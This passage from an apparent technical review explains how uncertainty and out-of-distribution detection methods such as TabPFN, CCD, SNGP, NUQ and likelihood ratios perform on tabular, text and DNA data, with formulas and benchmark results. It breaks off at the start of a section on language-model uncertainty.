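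$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big] = C + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big]$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is zero only when they are the same. The loss is therefore smallest when $q_\theta$ equals $p$.

For example, suppose the simulator picks each coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. Among simulated sequences that start with two heads, the third toss is heads three quarters of the time. A network that minimises the loss must therefore output 0.75 after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same value, although nobody has calculated a posterior for the coin.

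A hospital can use the network by supplying its labelled records as the context and a new patient's record as the query. The network then gives the label probabilities in one pass, without changing its weights. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how later versions of TabPFN also train on tables with missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers. The network can therefore learn how to handle missing values.

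### What the output leaves out

Like the image classifiers, the network has no term for an unlisted class, so it divides all the probability among the labels in the context.

Training also does little to make the network respond sensibly to unfamiliar rows. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that the context and the queries come from the same simulated process. Queries far from the context are therefore rare, and the network's output for them hardly affects the loss. A real table may also be unlike any the simulator produces. Minimising the loss only makes the network accurate on average over simulated tables, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on such a table, even for ordinary rows.

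Finally, TabPFN provides no posterior samples whose disagreement could serve as a score. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that it outputs only total uncertainty. Training several TabPFNs would not fix this, because they would differ in their weights, and the uncertainty that matters is about the rule behind the hospital's table.

### Recovering the epistemic part

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from how the prediction changes as the context grows. Let $g_k$ be the probability of label 1 for a given query after $k$ context rows. With $n$ rows in total, their estimate of the epistemic variance is

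$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2\,(g_k - g_{k-1})^2$$

If a coin lands heads about half the time, the $k$-th toss changes the prediction by about $0.5/k$, so each term of the sum is about 0.25. After 200 tosses, the estimate is 0.25/200 = 0.00125. The exact posterior variance with 100 heads is 0.00123.

Fortini and colleagues tested the method with TabPFN on simulated tables with ten columns. With 1,000 rows, the intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so at least 98% of the time on the three main tasks. With 200 rows, they contained it 87% to 97% of the time.

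The results far from the data are less useful for detection. On two tasks with curved classes, TabPFN gave all labels nearly equal probabilities in those regions, so total entropy was high, but the estimated epistemic part was low. Mutual information would therefore miss rows that total entropy catches, though total entropy also flags familiar rows with ambiguous labels. On a simpler task with a single straight boundary, epistemic uncertainty was highest outside the data, as it should be.

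The formula may explain the low values. If a far-away prediction stays at 0.5 as rows arrive, every change in it is zero, so the estimate is zero too. The same would happen with a Gaussian process that has an RBF kernel, even though its true posterior spread is largest far from the data. The estimate may therefore be failing where the context carries no information about the query, regardless of TabPFN's implicit posterior. The method is also valid only for large $n$ and under conditions that Fortini and colleagues could not check on TabPFN.

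Other methods measure how dependable a prediction is, which isn't quite the same as whether a row is familiar. Shi and colleagues gave TabPFN 20 random contexts of 100 protein mutations each and had it predict the effect of the same mutation each time. Six of the estimates showed the mutation making the protein more stable, and fourteen showed it making the protein less stable. Their method adds noise to the outcomes in the context, reruns the network, and widens the interval according to how far the estimates move. On seven real tasks, this raised the average share of intervals containing a reference value from 61–84% to 97–100%. *TabMGP* (2025) builds a posterior for quantities of scientific interest from TabPFN's predictions. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives a set of plausible predictions from TabPFN's logits and uses it to choose which rows to label next.

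Nguyen and colleagues deliberately create disagreement by briefly retraining the network's last layers to change its predictions on a batch of 128 new rows while keeping it correct on some labelled, familiar rows. These two goals conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar than when it is familiar, so the loss on the labelled rows ends up lower. The method raises an alarm if this loss is in the lowest 5% of losses seen with familiar batches.

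Using the better of TabPFN and TabICL for each data set, the method detected at least 99% of batches in six of the seven cases where the change in the data reduced accuracy. With TabPFN alone, two of those detection rates were 19% and 46%. The method also raised false alarms on almost every batch of the bank-marketing and diabetes data, where accuracy had barely changed or had improved. It judges whole batches, so it can't pick out one unfamiliar patient, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude unknown classes from its scope.

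### Simulating the outliers

A PFN can learn to reject rows directly if the simulator also produces rows that the PFN should reject. *FoMo-0D* (Shen, Wen and Akoglu, 2024) trains a PFN to label each query as an inlier or an outlier, given a context of unlabelled inliers. Its simulator draws a mixture of up to five Gaussians in up to 100 columns. Inliers come from the region containing the most probable 90% of the mixture. The simulator makes outliers by multiplying the variance of some columns by five and keeping rows that fall outside that region. For a single column with mean 0 and variance 1, the region ends at ±1.64, so 1.5 is an inlier and 1.8 is an outlier.

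Anyone who knew the exact mixture could label every row with certainty, so the ideal network's probability reflects only uncertainty about where the region ends, which more context rows would reduce. This approach uses Bayesian inference for detection more directly than TabPFN's label probabilities do. But the simulator also defines what counts as unknown, so a new disease whose measurements all fall inside the region counts as familiar.

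Shen and colleagues trained FoMo-0D on 1.6 million artificial tables and tested it on the real ones in ADBench. Its average rank was 11.9 (lower is better), compared with 9.0 for nearest-neighbour distance and 7.6 for the best of the 26 other detectors. The difference from nearest neighbours was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), though this doesn't show that the two are equally good. FoMo-0D has the advantage of needing no tuning for each table, since tuning is difficult without labelled outliers. When Shen and colleagues averaged the nearest-neighbour results over several settings, the nearest-neighbour rank worsened to 11.1.

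The choice of simulator matters a great deal. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on several kinds of artificial table and tested it on all of them. A *copula* describes how columns depend on each other, separately from each column's distribution. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Training tables | Copula test | Causal test | Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|
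| Copula, outliers with altered dependence | 0.994 | 0.759 | 0.748 |
| Causal, outliers with broken or reversed links | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.760 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.862 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| None (nearest neighbours) | 0.849 | 0.980 | 0.864 |

The copula-trained network was nearly perfect on the kind of outlier it was trained on but did much worse than nearest neighbours on the other two kinds. Mixing all the simulators did not solve this by itself, and it lowered the average AUROC on ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898. Ding and colleagues then made training favour tables that were neither too easy nor too hard for the network at that point, which raised the average to 0.926. Their final model, OutFormer, is also larger and averages several runs on different samples of rows and columns. It had the best average rank on ADBench, although its lead over nearest neighbours just missed significance (p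 = 0.06).

### New groups with familiar labels

ADBench doesn't show whether a detector can distinguish a new class from a new source of familiar classes. *CCD* ("context-calibrated detection") addresses this problem, which it calls *open-entity* detection. An entity is the source of a group of rows, such as a seller, a patient or a period of time, and it is open if the context contains none of its rows. The detector should accept an open entity's rows if their class is known and reject them if it isn't. For example, a marketplace should accept shoes from a new seller but flag a kind of product it has never listed. The medical benchmarks, by contrast, counted patients from another database as unknown.

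TabPFN can get this backwards. On a table of hand gestures, its median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar groups, 0.51 for known gestures from new groups, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. *CCD* explains the drop with a simplified model:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \frac{\alpha\pi_y + \sum_i \beta(\|x-x_i\|)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(\|x-x_i\|)}$$

Each context row $x_i$ adds a weight $\beta$ to its own label, and the weight shrinks with the row's distance from the new row. The prior probability of label $y$ is $\pi_y$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior. For example, suppose there are two labels with equal prior probability, $\alpha = 1$, and every context row has label A. If the context rows are close to the new row and their weights total 9, the probability of A is (9 + 0.5)/(9 + 1) = 0.95. If they are far away and their weights total 0.1, it is (0.1 + 0.5)/(0.1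 + 1) ≈ 0.55. This second result is the same whether the new row comes from a new seller or a new class.

This model doesn't describe TabPFN on every table. On three tables, confidence increased with distance from the context, and using low confidence to detect unknown classes gave an AUROC of only 0.13–0.23.

The *CCD* algorithm uses the context to find out how rows of known classes normally score when they come from new groups. It splits the groups into up to five parts, removes one part at a time, and scores the removed rows using the rest as context. This requires extra passes through the network but no retraining. The algorithm then repeats the process with the rows split at random, so that other rows from the same group usually remain in the context.

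It calculates four scores for each new row: the average distance to the ten nearest context rows, the same distance along only the directions that separate known classes, the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's internal features, and low confidence. It then ranks each score among the scores of the removed groups and converts that rank to the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. For example, a distance greater than 97.5% of the removed groups' distances becomes 1.96.

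Distances that react strongly to new groups get less weight. If a distance is higher for removed groups than for randomly removed rows with probability $S$, its weight is proportional to $1 - 2|S - \tfrac12|$, or 0.8 for $S = 0.6$ and 0.2 for $S = 0.9$. With $v$ for the rescaled weighted sum of the three distances and $u$ for the low-confidence score, the final score is

$$s = \frac{v + a\,u}{1+a}$$

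where $a$ is the share of rows from removed groups that TabPFN still predicts with over 90% confidence. Confidence therefore counts for little when new groups usually make TabPFN unsure.

The tests used 14 tables and 16 other detectors. In each table, the smallest class with at least 30 rows served as the unknown class, and all test rows came from new groups or later periods. For comparison, the "familiar groups" column keeps the same unknown rows but takes its known rows from a random split. All figures except those in the last column are average AUROC scores.

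| Method | Familiar groups | New groups | Worst table, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, TabPFN | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.131 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.786 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Mahalanobis, original columns | 0.738 | 0.712 | 0.465 |
| Mahalanobis, TabPFN features | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.506 |
| FoMo-0D | 0.710 | 0.676 | 0.254 |
| OutFormer | 0.748 | 0.682 | 0.464 |
| Outlier detector based on TabPFN | – | 0.749 | 0.341 |
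| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.488 |

CCD's lead was significant against 14 of the 16 detectors, but not against the TabPFN-based outlier detector or the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's features. When TabICL replaced TabPFN, CCD kept a similar lead over a tuned nearest-neighbour detector. But it did no better than chance on its worst table. When the second-smallest class was the unknown, its average fell to 0.689, compared with 0.641 for the tuned detector.

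Most of the performance comes from the distances. Removing the confidence score lowered the average AUROC by 0.033, to about 0.78, whereas the confidence score alone reached only 0.566. TabPFN's approximate Bayesian prediction therefore helps, but it detects unfamiliar rows poorly by itself.

The paper has no limitations section, but several limitations follow from its assumptions. The calibration is valid only if future groups resemble a random draw from the same population as the groups in the context, so a hospital that opens a children's ward can't rely on it. The table also needs dates or a column that identifies the groups. The distance along class-separating directions can't detect a class that differs only in other columns, which is why CCD keeps the other distances.

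### How much depends on the simulator

TabPFN removes one earlier obstacle, the lack of ready-made features for tables. Compared with the original columns, its features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by 0.118 with familiar groups but by only 0.024 with new groups. The features also respond strongly to differences that a user may want to ignore.

The simulator that generates the training tables mostly determines which inputs should look unfamiliar. This is practical because it is easier to write a program that produces blanks and faulty measurements than to express them as a prior over network weights. But a hospital can't adjust the simulator's prior without training a new network, and it can't easily tell whether its own table resembles the simulated ones.

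Making the simulator more realistic doesn't reliably help either. Drift-Resilient TabPFN trains on artificial tables whose rules change over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on their 14 data sets and found that it did not close the accuracy gap on shifted data and made results worse on three of them.

FoMo-0D and OutFormer come closest to learning detection, but their contexts contain neither class labels nor groups, so they can't learn to accept a new seller while rejecting a new product. A simulator could generate both kinds of novelty and label them correctly. Its developers would have to decide how much sellers differ within a product category and how much categories differ from one another, and settings that suit shoe listings may not suit patient data.

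## Does it work when the task is to classify text or other symbol sequences?

Text classifiers, like tabular foundation models, usually start from a network trained by someone else. A bank building an assistant to recognise customers' requests might start with BERT, an *encoder* from 2018 that learned to represent text by predicting hidden words in a large general collection. The bank adds an output layer with one label for each kind of request, called an *intent*, and *fine-tunes* the network on its own labelled examples. An unknown input is then a request unlike the bank's examples, even if the encoder was originally trained on thousands of similar sentences.

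An encoder receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In the hospital example, a new ward could be detected because it had its own column with a weight still at the prior. That signal is missing here because a word that never appeared in the bank's examples already has numbers from the encoder's earlier training, and nothing marks them as untested on the bank's task.

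Texts also vary in length, and longer texts tend to get lower probabilities. If a language model gives every token a probability of 0.1, a five-token request has a probability of 0.00001 and a ten-token request has one of 0.0000000001, though neither is stranger than the other. Researchers therefore often use *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities and equals 10 for both requests.

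The hardest problem is that similar wording doesn't imply similar meaning. Suppose the bank's examples include "Can you transfer money to my daughter?" and "Can you close my account?" A customer then asks, "Can you transfer my account to my daughter?" The assistant has no intent for changing an account's owner, but every word in the request is familiar. Another customer writes, "Bung my mate fifty quid." This is an ordinary transfer, but only "my" appears in the examples. A detector that counts unfamiliar words would accept the first request and reject the second, the reverse of what the bank needs.

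### New subjects and new styles

An older study explains why a single score rarely handles both requests. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into *semantic* features $s$, which depend on the label, and *background* features $b$, such as style, which don't. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

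The factor $p(b)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels. Slang therefore can't change the confidence of an ideal classifier, but it lowers the density $p(x) = p(s)\,p(b)$.

Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English data sets. Their prediction-based score was the highest label probability from RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. Their density-based score was perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model that they fine-tuned on the known texts. The table gives the AUROC for some of the pairs. In the last two rows, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

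| Known texts | Unknown texts | Main change | Highest probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews of another length (IMDB) | background | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
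| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | background | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, while label probability did better on both semantic pairs. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but the result fits the derivation.

Detecting a new style isn't always useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of its own test reviews, so abstaining on Yelp would have discarded mostly correct answers. But the accuracy of the classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE. Another weakness of perplexity is that repeated words make a text easier to predict, which can make a strange text look familiar.

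Both scores came from a single setting of the weights. The study didn't test whether a posterior over the weights would respond to style as well. In principle it could, because limited training data may leave it unclear whether a word like "quid" matters for the label, and samples from the posterior could then disagree about it.

### Keeping different requests apart

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process*, or SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. With an RBF kernel, this output layer stays uncertain about features far from those of the training examples. That doesn't help if the network maps an out-of-scope request to the same features as an in-scope one, so SNGP also changes the hidden layers.

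Many networks consist of *residual* layers, each of which computes a correction $g(h)$ and adds it to its input $h$. *Spectral normalization* limits how much a weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the correction stretches differences by a factor of at most $a < 1$, then

$$(1-a)\,\|h-h'\| \;\le\; \|h + g(h) - h' - g(h')\| \;\le\; (1+a)\,\|h-h'\|$$

so two different inputs can't end up with the same features. With $a = 0.1$, twelve layers can shrink a distance to no less than 28% of its original size. With $a = 0.5$, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.02%, which is practically no guarantee.

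An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large training sets, so SNGP approximates it. It passes the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random settings, then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the results. It uses a Laplace approximation to get a posterior over only these weights. SNGP then uses the predictive variance to shrink the logits, much as in Kristiadi and colleagues' formula for two labels. Far from the training examples, the logits also return roughly to zero, so the label probabilities become nearly equal. Each prediction takes one pass through the network.

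Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, justify equal probabilities as a protection against the worst case. If $q$ is the probability that an input comes from the known domain and there are $K$ labels, the safest prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = q\,p_{\text{known}}(y \mid x) + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose an assistant with 150 intents gives "transfer money" a probability of 0.97, but $q$ is only 0.2. The combined probability is 0.194 + 0.005, or about 0.20, so the assistant would abstain with a sensible threshold. Liu and colleagues note that the rule is conservative. It assumes that unknown inputs are as misleading as possible, whereas a real one may closely resemble a known class.

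SNGP was tested with BERT on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. The SNGP paper describes CLINC as having 150 intents with 150 training sentences each, plus 1,500 out-of-scope requests, which were used only for testing. MC dropout used ten passes, and the deep ensemble used ten networks.

| Method | Accuracy on known intents | AUROC for out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.897 |
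| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.969 |
| MC dropout | 96.1% | 0.938 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 97.4% | 0.973 |

SNGP's lead over the deep ensemble is smaller than the reported variation between runs (±0.01), so the two are best treated as equal. That is still a good result for SNGP because it needs one network instead of ten. Its lead over ordinary BERT is clear, and each of the two changes improved the AUROC on its own.

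It is less clear why the method works on text. Spectral normalization preserves distances between the layers' numerical inputs, but those distances need not match differences in meaning. "Freeze my card" and "Unfreeze my card" may start out close together, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will move them apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that surface distance can differ from distance in meaning, and call the improvement on images and text perhaps surprising.

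*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the July 2026 survey, still counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods. It also notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty between different peaks of the posterior, which a deep ensemble can capture. On CLINC, though, an ensemble of SNGPs improved the AUROC by only 0.004.

### Letting similar examples vote

A bank may have too few examples to retrain its encoder with SNGP's constraints. In 2022, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed a method called NUQ that works on the features of an already trained network. It estimates label probabilities with the *Nadaraya–Watson* formula, a weighted vote among the training examples:

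$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x-x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]}{\sum_i K(x-x_i)}$$

The weight $K$ shrinks as the distance between the features of the new text and those of example $i$ grows. The *CCD* paper's simplified model of TabPFN uses the same vote but adds a prior.

The vote is less reliable where there are few examples. For two labels, with $\hat p$ now the estimated probability of one of them, its standard deviation is approximately

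$$\tau(x) = \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{p(x)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $p(x)$ is their density around $x$, and $C$ depends on the choice of $K$. NUQ uses $1.6\,\tau$ as its epistemic score. Suppose $C/N = 0.0001$ and the leading label has a probability of 0.9. If the density is 0.01, $\tau$ is 0.03 and the score is 0.05. If the density is 100 times lower, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the score is 0.48, although the label probabilities haven't changed.

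Kotelevskii and colleagues modify Chow's rule for abstaining by adding a safety margin of $z\tau$ to the estimated chance of error. The classifier abstains if the total exceeds the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.2 and $z = 1.645$, the totals in the example are 0.15 and 0.59, so it classifies the first text and abstains on the second. They prove that the rule's average penalty approaches the lowest possible as training data accumulate.

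The derivation assumes that the correct label for a given input has the same distribution in training and in use. New intents break this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover them, though the density in the formula can still distinguish them from known ones. If all the voting neighbours have the same label, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero, and so is the epistemic score, however far away those neighbours are. An implementation has to keep $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ above zero to detect unfamiliar texts in this case.

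The text experiments used ELECTRA, another encoder from BERT's generation, with small subsets of the training data. NUQ detected out-of-scope requests better than MC dropout on all three tasks, which included CLINC. SNGP did somewhat better than NUQ on ROSTD, another set of assistant requests, but substantially worse on CLINC. SNGP also sometimes did worse than using an ordinary network's highest label probability. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who used all of CLINC's training data, but they suggest that SNGP's result depends on having enough examples.

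A density method that fits Gaussians to the features also did badly on CLINC and ROSTD. Kotelevskii and colleagues attribute this to the features not forming Gaussian clusters when training data are scarce. In separate tests, where methods had to abstain on uncertain but in-domain texts, most performed similarly once they had more data.

### Does averaging over weights help with text?

SNGP and NUQ both use a single encoder. Evidence for the more usual Bayesian approach is mixed.

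In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem and three colleagues applied MC dropout to convolutional networks, which scan text for short patterns, on news and sentiment data. They found that Bayesian quantities underestimated uncertainty and that predictive entropy detected new classes better. In *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) then surveyed Bayesian deep learning and compared methods on six text data sets. According to the description of their code, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *uncertainty-bench* page, they hoped to encourage more work on hybrids of existing methods.

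Other work from that period only partly supported averaging. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) found that ordinary softmax confidence could match or beat a lower-compute form of MC dropout that drops units in only part of the network, though full dropout might still be better. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier compared methods in three languages in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. Pre-trained models and ensembles did best overall, but the uncertainty estimates sometimes got worse with more training data. Li and colleagues found something similar with images.

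More recent comparisons haven't settled the question. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Its nearer unknowns were sentiment texts about other subjects, so in Arora and colleagues' terms they mainly tested a change of background. A deep ensemble gave the best results overall, while MC dropout improved only the detection of unknown texts. To save computation, the ensemble's members shared one BERT encoder and differed only in their classifiers, so their predictions could differ only because they used the same features differently.

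Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, used a multilingual version of BERT to separate simple sentences from complex ones. They trained it on five languages and tested it on text from other sources, some in new languages. Its F1 score fell from 0.83 on the original data to 0.68 on encyclopedia text and 0.67 on Spanish news. They compared nine uncertainty scores, including four based on MC dropout.

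The paper's abstract recommends MC dropout as the more robust choice when the domain changes or data are scarce, but the detailed results are less favourable to it. Softmax confidence did well on nearly every measure. Averaging that confidence over dropout passes had a clear advantage on only one, the F1 score after abstaining on the least certain 5% of sentences. Abstaining on the least certain 10% raised the F1 score on the original data from 0.81 to 0.85. Uncertainty therefore helps to find errors, but the study didn't test whether it detects unknown classes, because every test sentence was either simple or complex.

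Khallaf and Sharoff chose a BERT-sized encoder partly because larger language models don't consistently classify text better. But models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they detect unknown inputs, as the intensive-care benchmark showed. A newer model that represents meaning more precisely might separate a transfer of money from a transfer of ownership much better, or it might represent both so smoothly that neither looks unusual.

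### Bacteria discovered after training

DNA is also a sequence of symbols, but with only four letters, A, C, G and T. Laboratories identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA. An estimated 60–80% of sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has described yet, so unknown inputs are normal in this task.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark that reproduces this situation. The known inputs are 250-letter fragments from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The unknowns used for tuning come from 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and those used for the final test come from 60 classes discovered later. Unlike in McDougall and colleagues' experiments, the test unknowns didn't influence the tuning.

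A density model of the known fragments detected the new bacteria poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626, because its probabilities mostly followed the share of G and C in a fragment. That share varies between 16.5% and 75% across bacteria and is often similar in related groups. A model that had learned only that G and C each make up 30% of the letters, and A and T 20% each, would give a 250-letter fragment with 175 Gs and Cs about 640 million times the probability of one with 125, whatever species they come from.

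To remove this effect, Ren and colleagues train a second model, the *background model*, on the same fragments after replacing random letters. With a suitable replacement rate, usually 10–20%, this destroys patterns specific to the known bacteria but leaves much of the overall letter composition. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

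where $\theta$ are the weights of the original model and $\theta_0$ those of the background model. If both models prefer G and C equally, this preference cancels. Suppose a fragment also has a ten-letter pattern typical of a known species, and the original model gives each of its letters a probability of 0.9, while the background model gives 0.25. The pattern adds $10\log(0.9/0.25)$, or about 12.8, to the score. A low score therefore means that the fragment lacks patterns that distinguish the known bacteria from the background. The relative Mahalanobis score makes the same kind of correction with Gaussians.

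| Score | AUROC for new bacteria |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 |
| Highest label probability, one classifier | 0.634 |
| Ensemble of 5 classifiers | 0.682 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |

The ratio beat even the ensemble of 20 classifiers. It requires choosing a replacement rate, and the best result also depended on penalising large weights in the background model. Ren and colleagues tuned the rate and the penalty on the unknown bacteria from 2011–2016, and a laboratory could do something similar by holding back its most recent discoveries. The Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, possibly because the old and new bacteria belong to the same branches of the family tree.

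Liu and colleagues later ran SNGP on this benchmark, where it reached an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.640 for an ordinary network, 0.641 for MC dropout and 0.671 for a deep ensemble. SNGP had reached 0.969 on CLINC, so a method's result on text is a poor guide to its performance on other symbol sequences. One likely reason for the gap is that BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text, whereas the DNA classifier learned its features from the ten known classes.

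None of these scores is good enough to filter real samples. At a threshold that correctly identifies 80% of one group (known or unknown fragments), the likelihood ratio misidentifies 47% of the other. If 70% of the fragments are unknown, about half of those that pass the filter are unknown (58% if the threshold is set on the known fragments, 47% if it is set on the unknown ones).

### Confident errors about digital organisms

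In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) searched for symbol sequences that a classifier gets wrong with full confidence. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs can copy themselves and evolve. Each program was a sequence of nine instructions from a set of 26. In earlier work, researchers had tested all 5.4 trillion such sequences and found 36,171 that replicate, so the correct answer is known for every possible input.

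Researchers trained a small neural network on equal numbers of replicators and randomly chosen non-replicators, and it labelled 99.97% of the test sequences correctly. They then changed arbitrary sequences one instruction at a time, keeping a change only if it increased the network's confidence that the sequence was a replicator. By 150 queries, the average confidence had reached 100%, but none of the 1,560 searches had found a real replicator. Most ended three or four instructions away from one.

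Six other classifiers had similar weaknesses. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the least vulnerable. Its top confidence averaged 41% or 75%, depending on the starting sequences. Boosted trees reached 97%.

The experiment shows that high test accuracy doesn't prevent confident errors. It did not include a Bayesian neural network, a deep ensemble or any rule for abstaining, so it did not test whether posterior samples would agree on those errors. The network already used dropout in training, so repeating the search with dropout left on would be an easy first test. A harder test would also search for sequences on which all the samples agree.

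It is debatable whether these sequences count as unknown inputs. They are non-replicators, a class the network had seen in training, although examples so close to a replicator must have been extremely rare. Adding a "none of these" label would not solve the problem, because one of the two existing labels is correct.

The search was also designed to find errors. When Gupta and Adami instead accepted every random change, the highest confidence in 300 queries averaged only 19–29%. Universe Today nevertheless quotes Adami as calling the chance of encountering a misleading sequence "substantial", and the rarity of replicators supports his view. In the test, the network wrongly accepted 2 of 3,618 random non-replicators. If that rate holds for all possible sequences, it would accept about 3 billion non-replicators, or about 83,000 for every real replicator.

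The search for life on other planets, where samples may be unlike anything on Earth, motivated the study. However, the classifiers proposed for that search analyse chemical measurements instead of symbol sequences, and Gupta and Adami say their result only suggests a similar weakness in those classifiers.

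## Does it work when a language model generates its answer?

A text classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a large language model (LLM) writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A detector could treat the vocabulary as a very long list of labels and apply the scores from the image experiments to each token, but uncertainty about the next token is often only uncertainty about wording. Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might answer "Canberra" half the time and "It's Canberra" the other half. The entropy of the first token is then 1 bit, although both answers name the same city.

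### What is unknown to a model trained on almost everything?

In the image experiments, researchers created unknown inputs by leaving a class out of the training data. That is hard to do with an LLM, because its training text covers most subjects. Developers often keep that text secret too, so a researcher can't check whether it included a particular disease or court case.

*Innovation* (2026) divides all possible statements into *observed* ones, which occur in the training text, and *unobserved* ones, which don't. This definition is precise, at least for someone with access to the text. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the unobserved statements under the distribution that the training text came from.

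A language model doesn't necessarily need to abstain when a statement is missing from its training text. A model that can add will get 4,817 + 2,965 = 7,782 right even if that sum never appears there. Frequent appearance doesn't make a statement true either, since a popular myth may appear thousands of times.

Wrong answers also don't reliably show which questions are unfamiliar to a model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on medical tasks and had physicians audit the remaining errors. The physicians attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

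Because unfamiliar questions are hard to identify, many studies test whether a score detects wrong answers instead. AUROC then measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, not unknown inputs from known ones. A score can do well on this test without detecting unfamiliar questions.

### Sampling all the weights

Storing a posterior over all the weights of an LLM takes a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion weights, an independent Gaussian for each weight requires 16 billion numbers, and ten stored samples take 160 GB at two bytes per weight.

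Variational training can work for smaller language models. *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, by Team Approx-Bayes, describes using a variational method to train three versions of GPT-2, with 125, 355 and 773 million weights, on 49.2 billion tokens. The method reduced perplexity by about 0.2–0.4 compared with a standard optimiser and took slightly longer. However, lower perplexity on ordinary text is not evidence that a model detects unknown inputs better.

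*The Ray Tracing Sampler* (Behroozi, 2025) applies its method to models as large as the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 on a single consumer graphics card. The usual alternative, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through the possible weight settings like a ball rolling over a landscape, where low ground represents a good fit. With a large data set, the program estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step. Errors in these estimates add energy to the ball, which is called *heating*, so it spends too much time where the fit is poor.

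Behroozi replaces the ball with a ray of light. The ray bends according to how well the weights fit the data but travels at a constant speed, so errors in the slope can't make it faster. According to the paper, this makes the sampler orders of magnitude more resistant to heating and lets it cross regions of poor fit that separate good solutions.

*Arizona astronomer creates ray-tracing method to make AI less overconfident*, from Digital Watch, compares the method to consulting a "whole range of experts". Whether these experts disagree about unfamiliar questions depends on the prior, however good the sampler is. GPT-2, released in 2019, is also far smaller than today's leading models.

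### Sampling a small adapter

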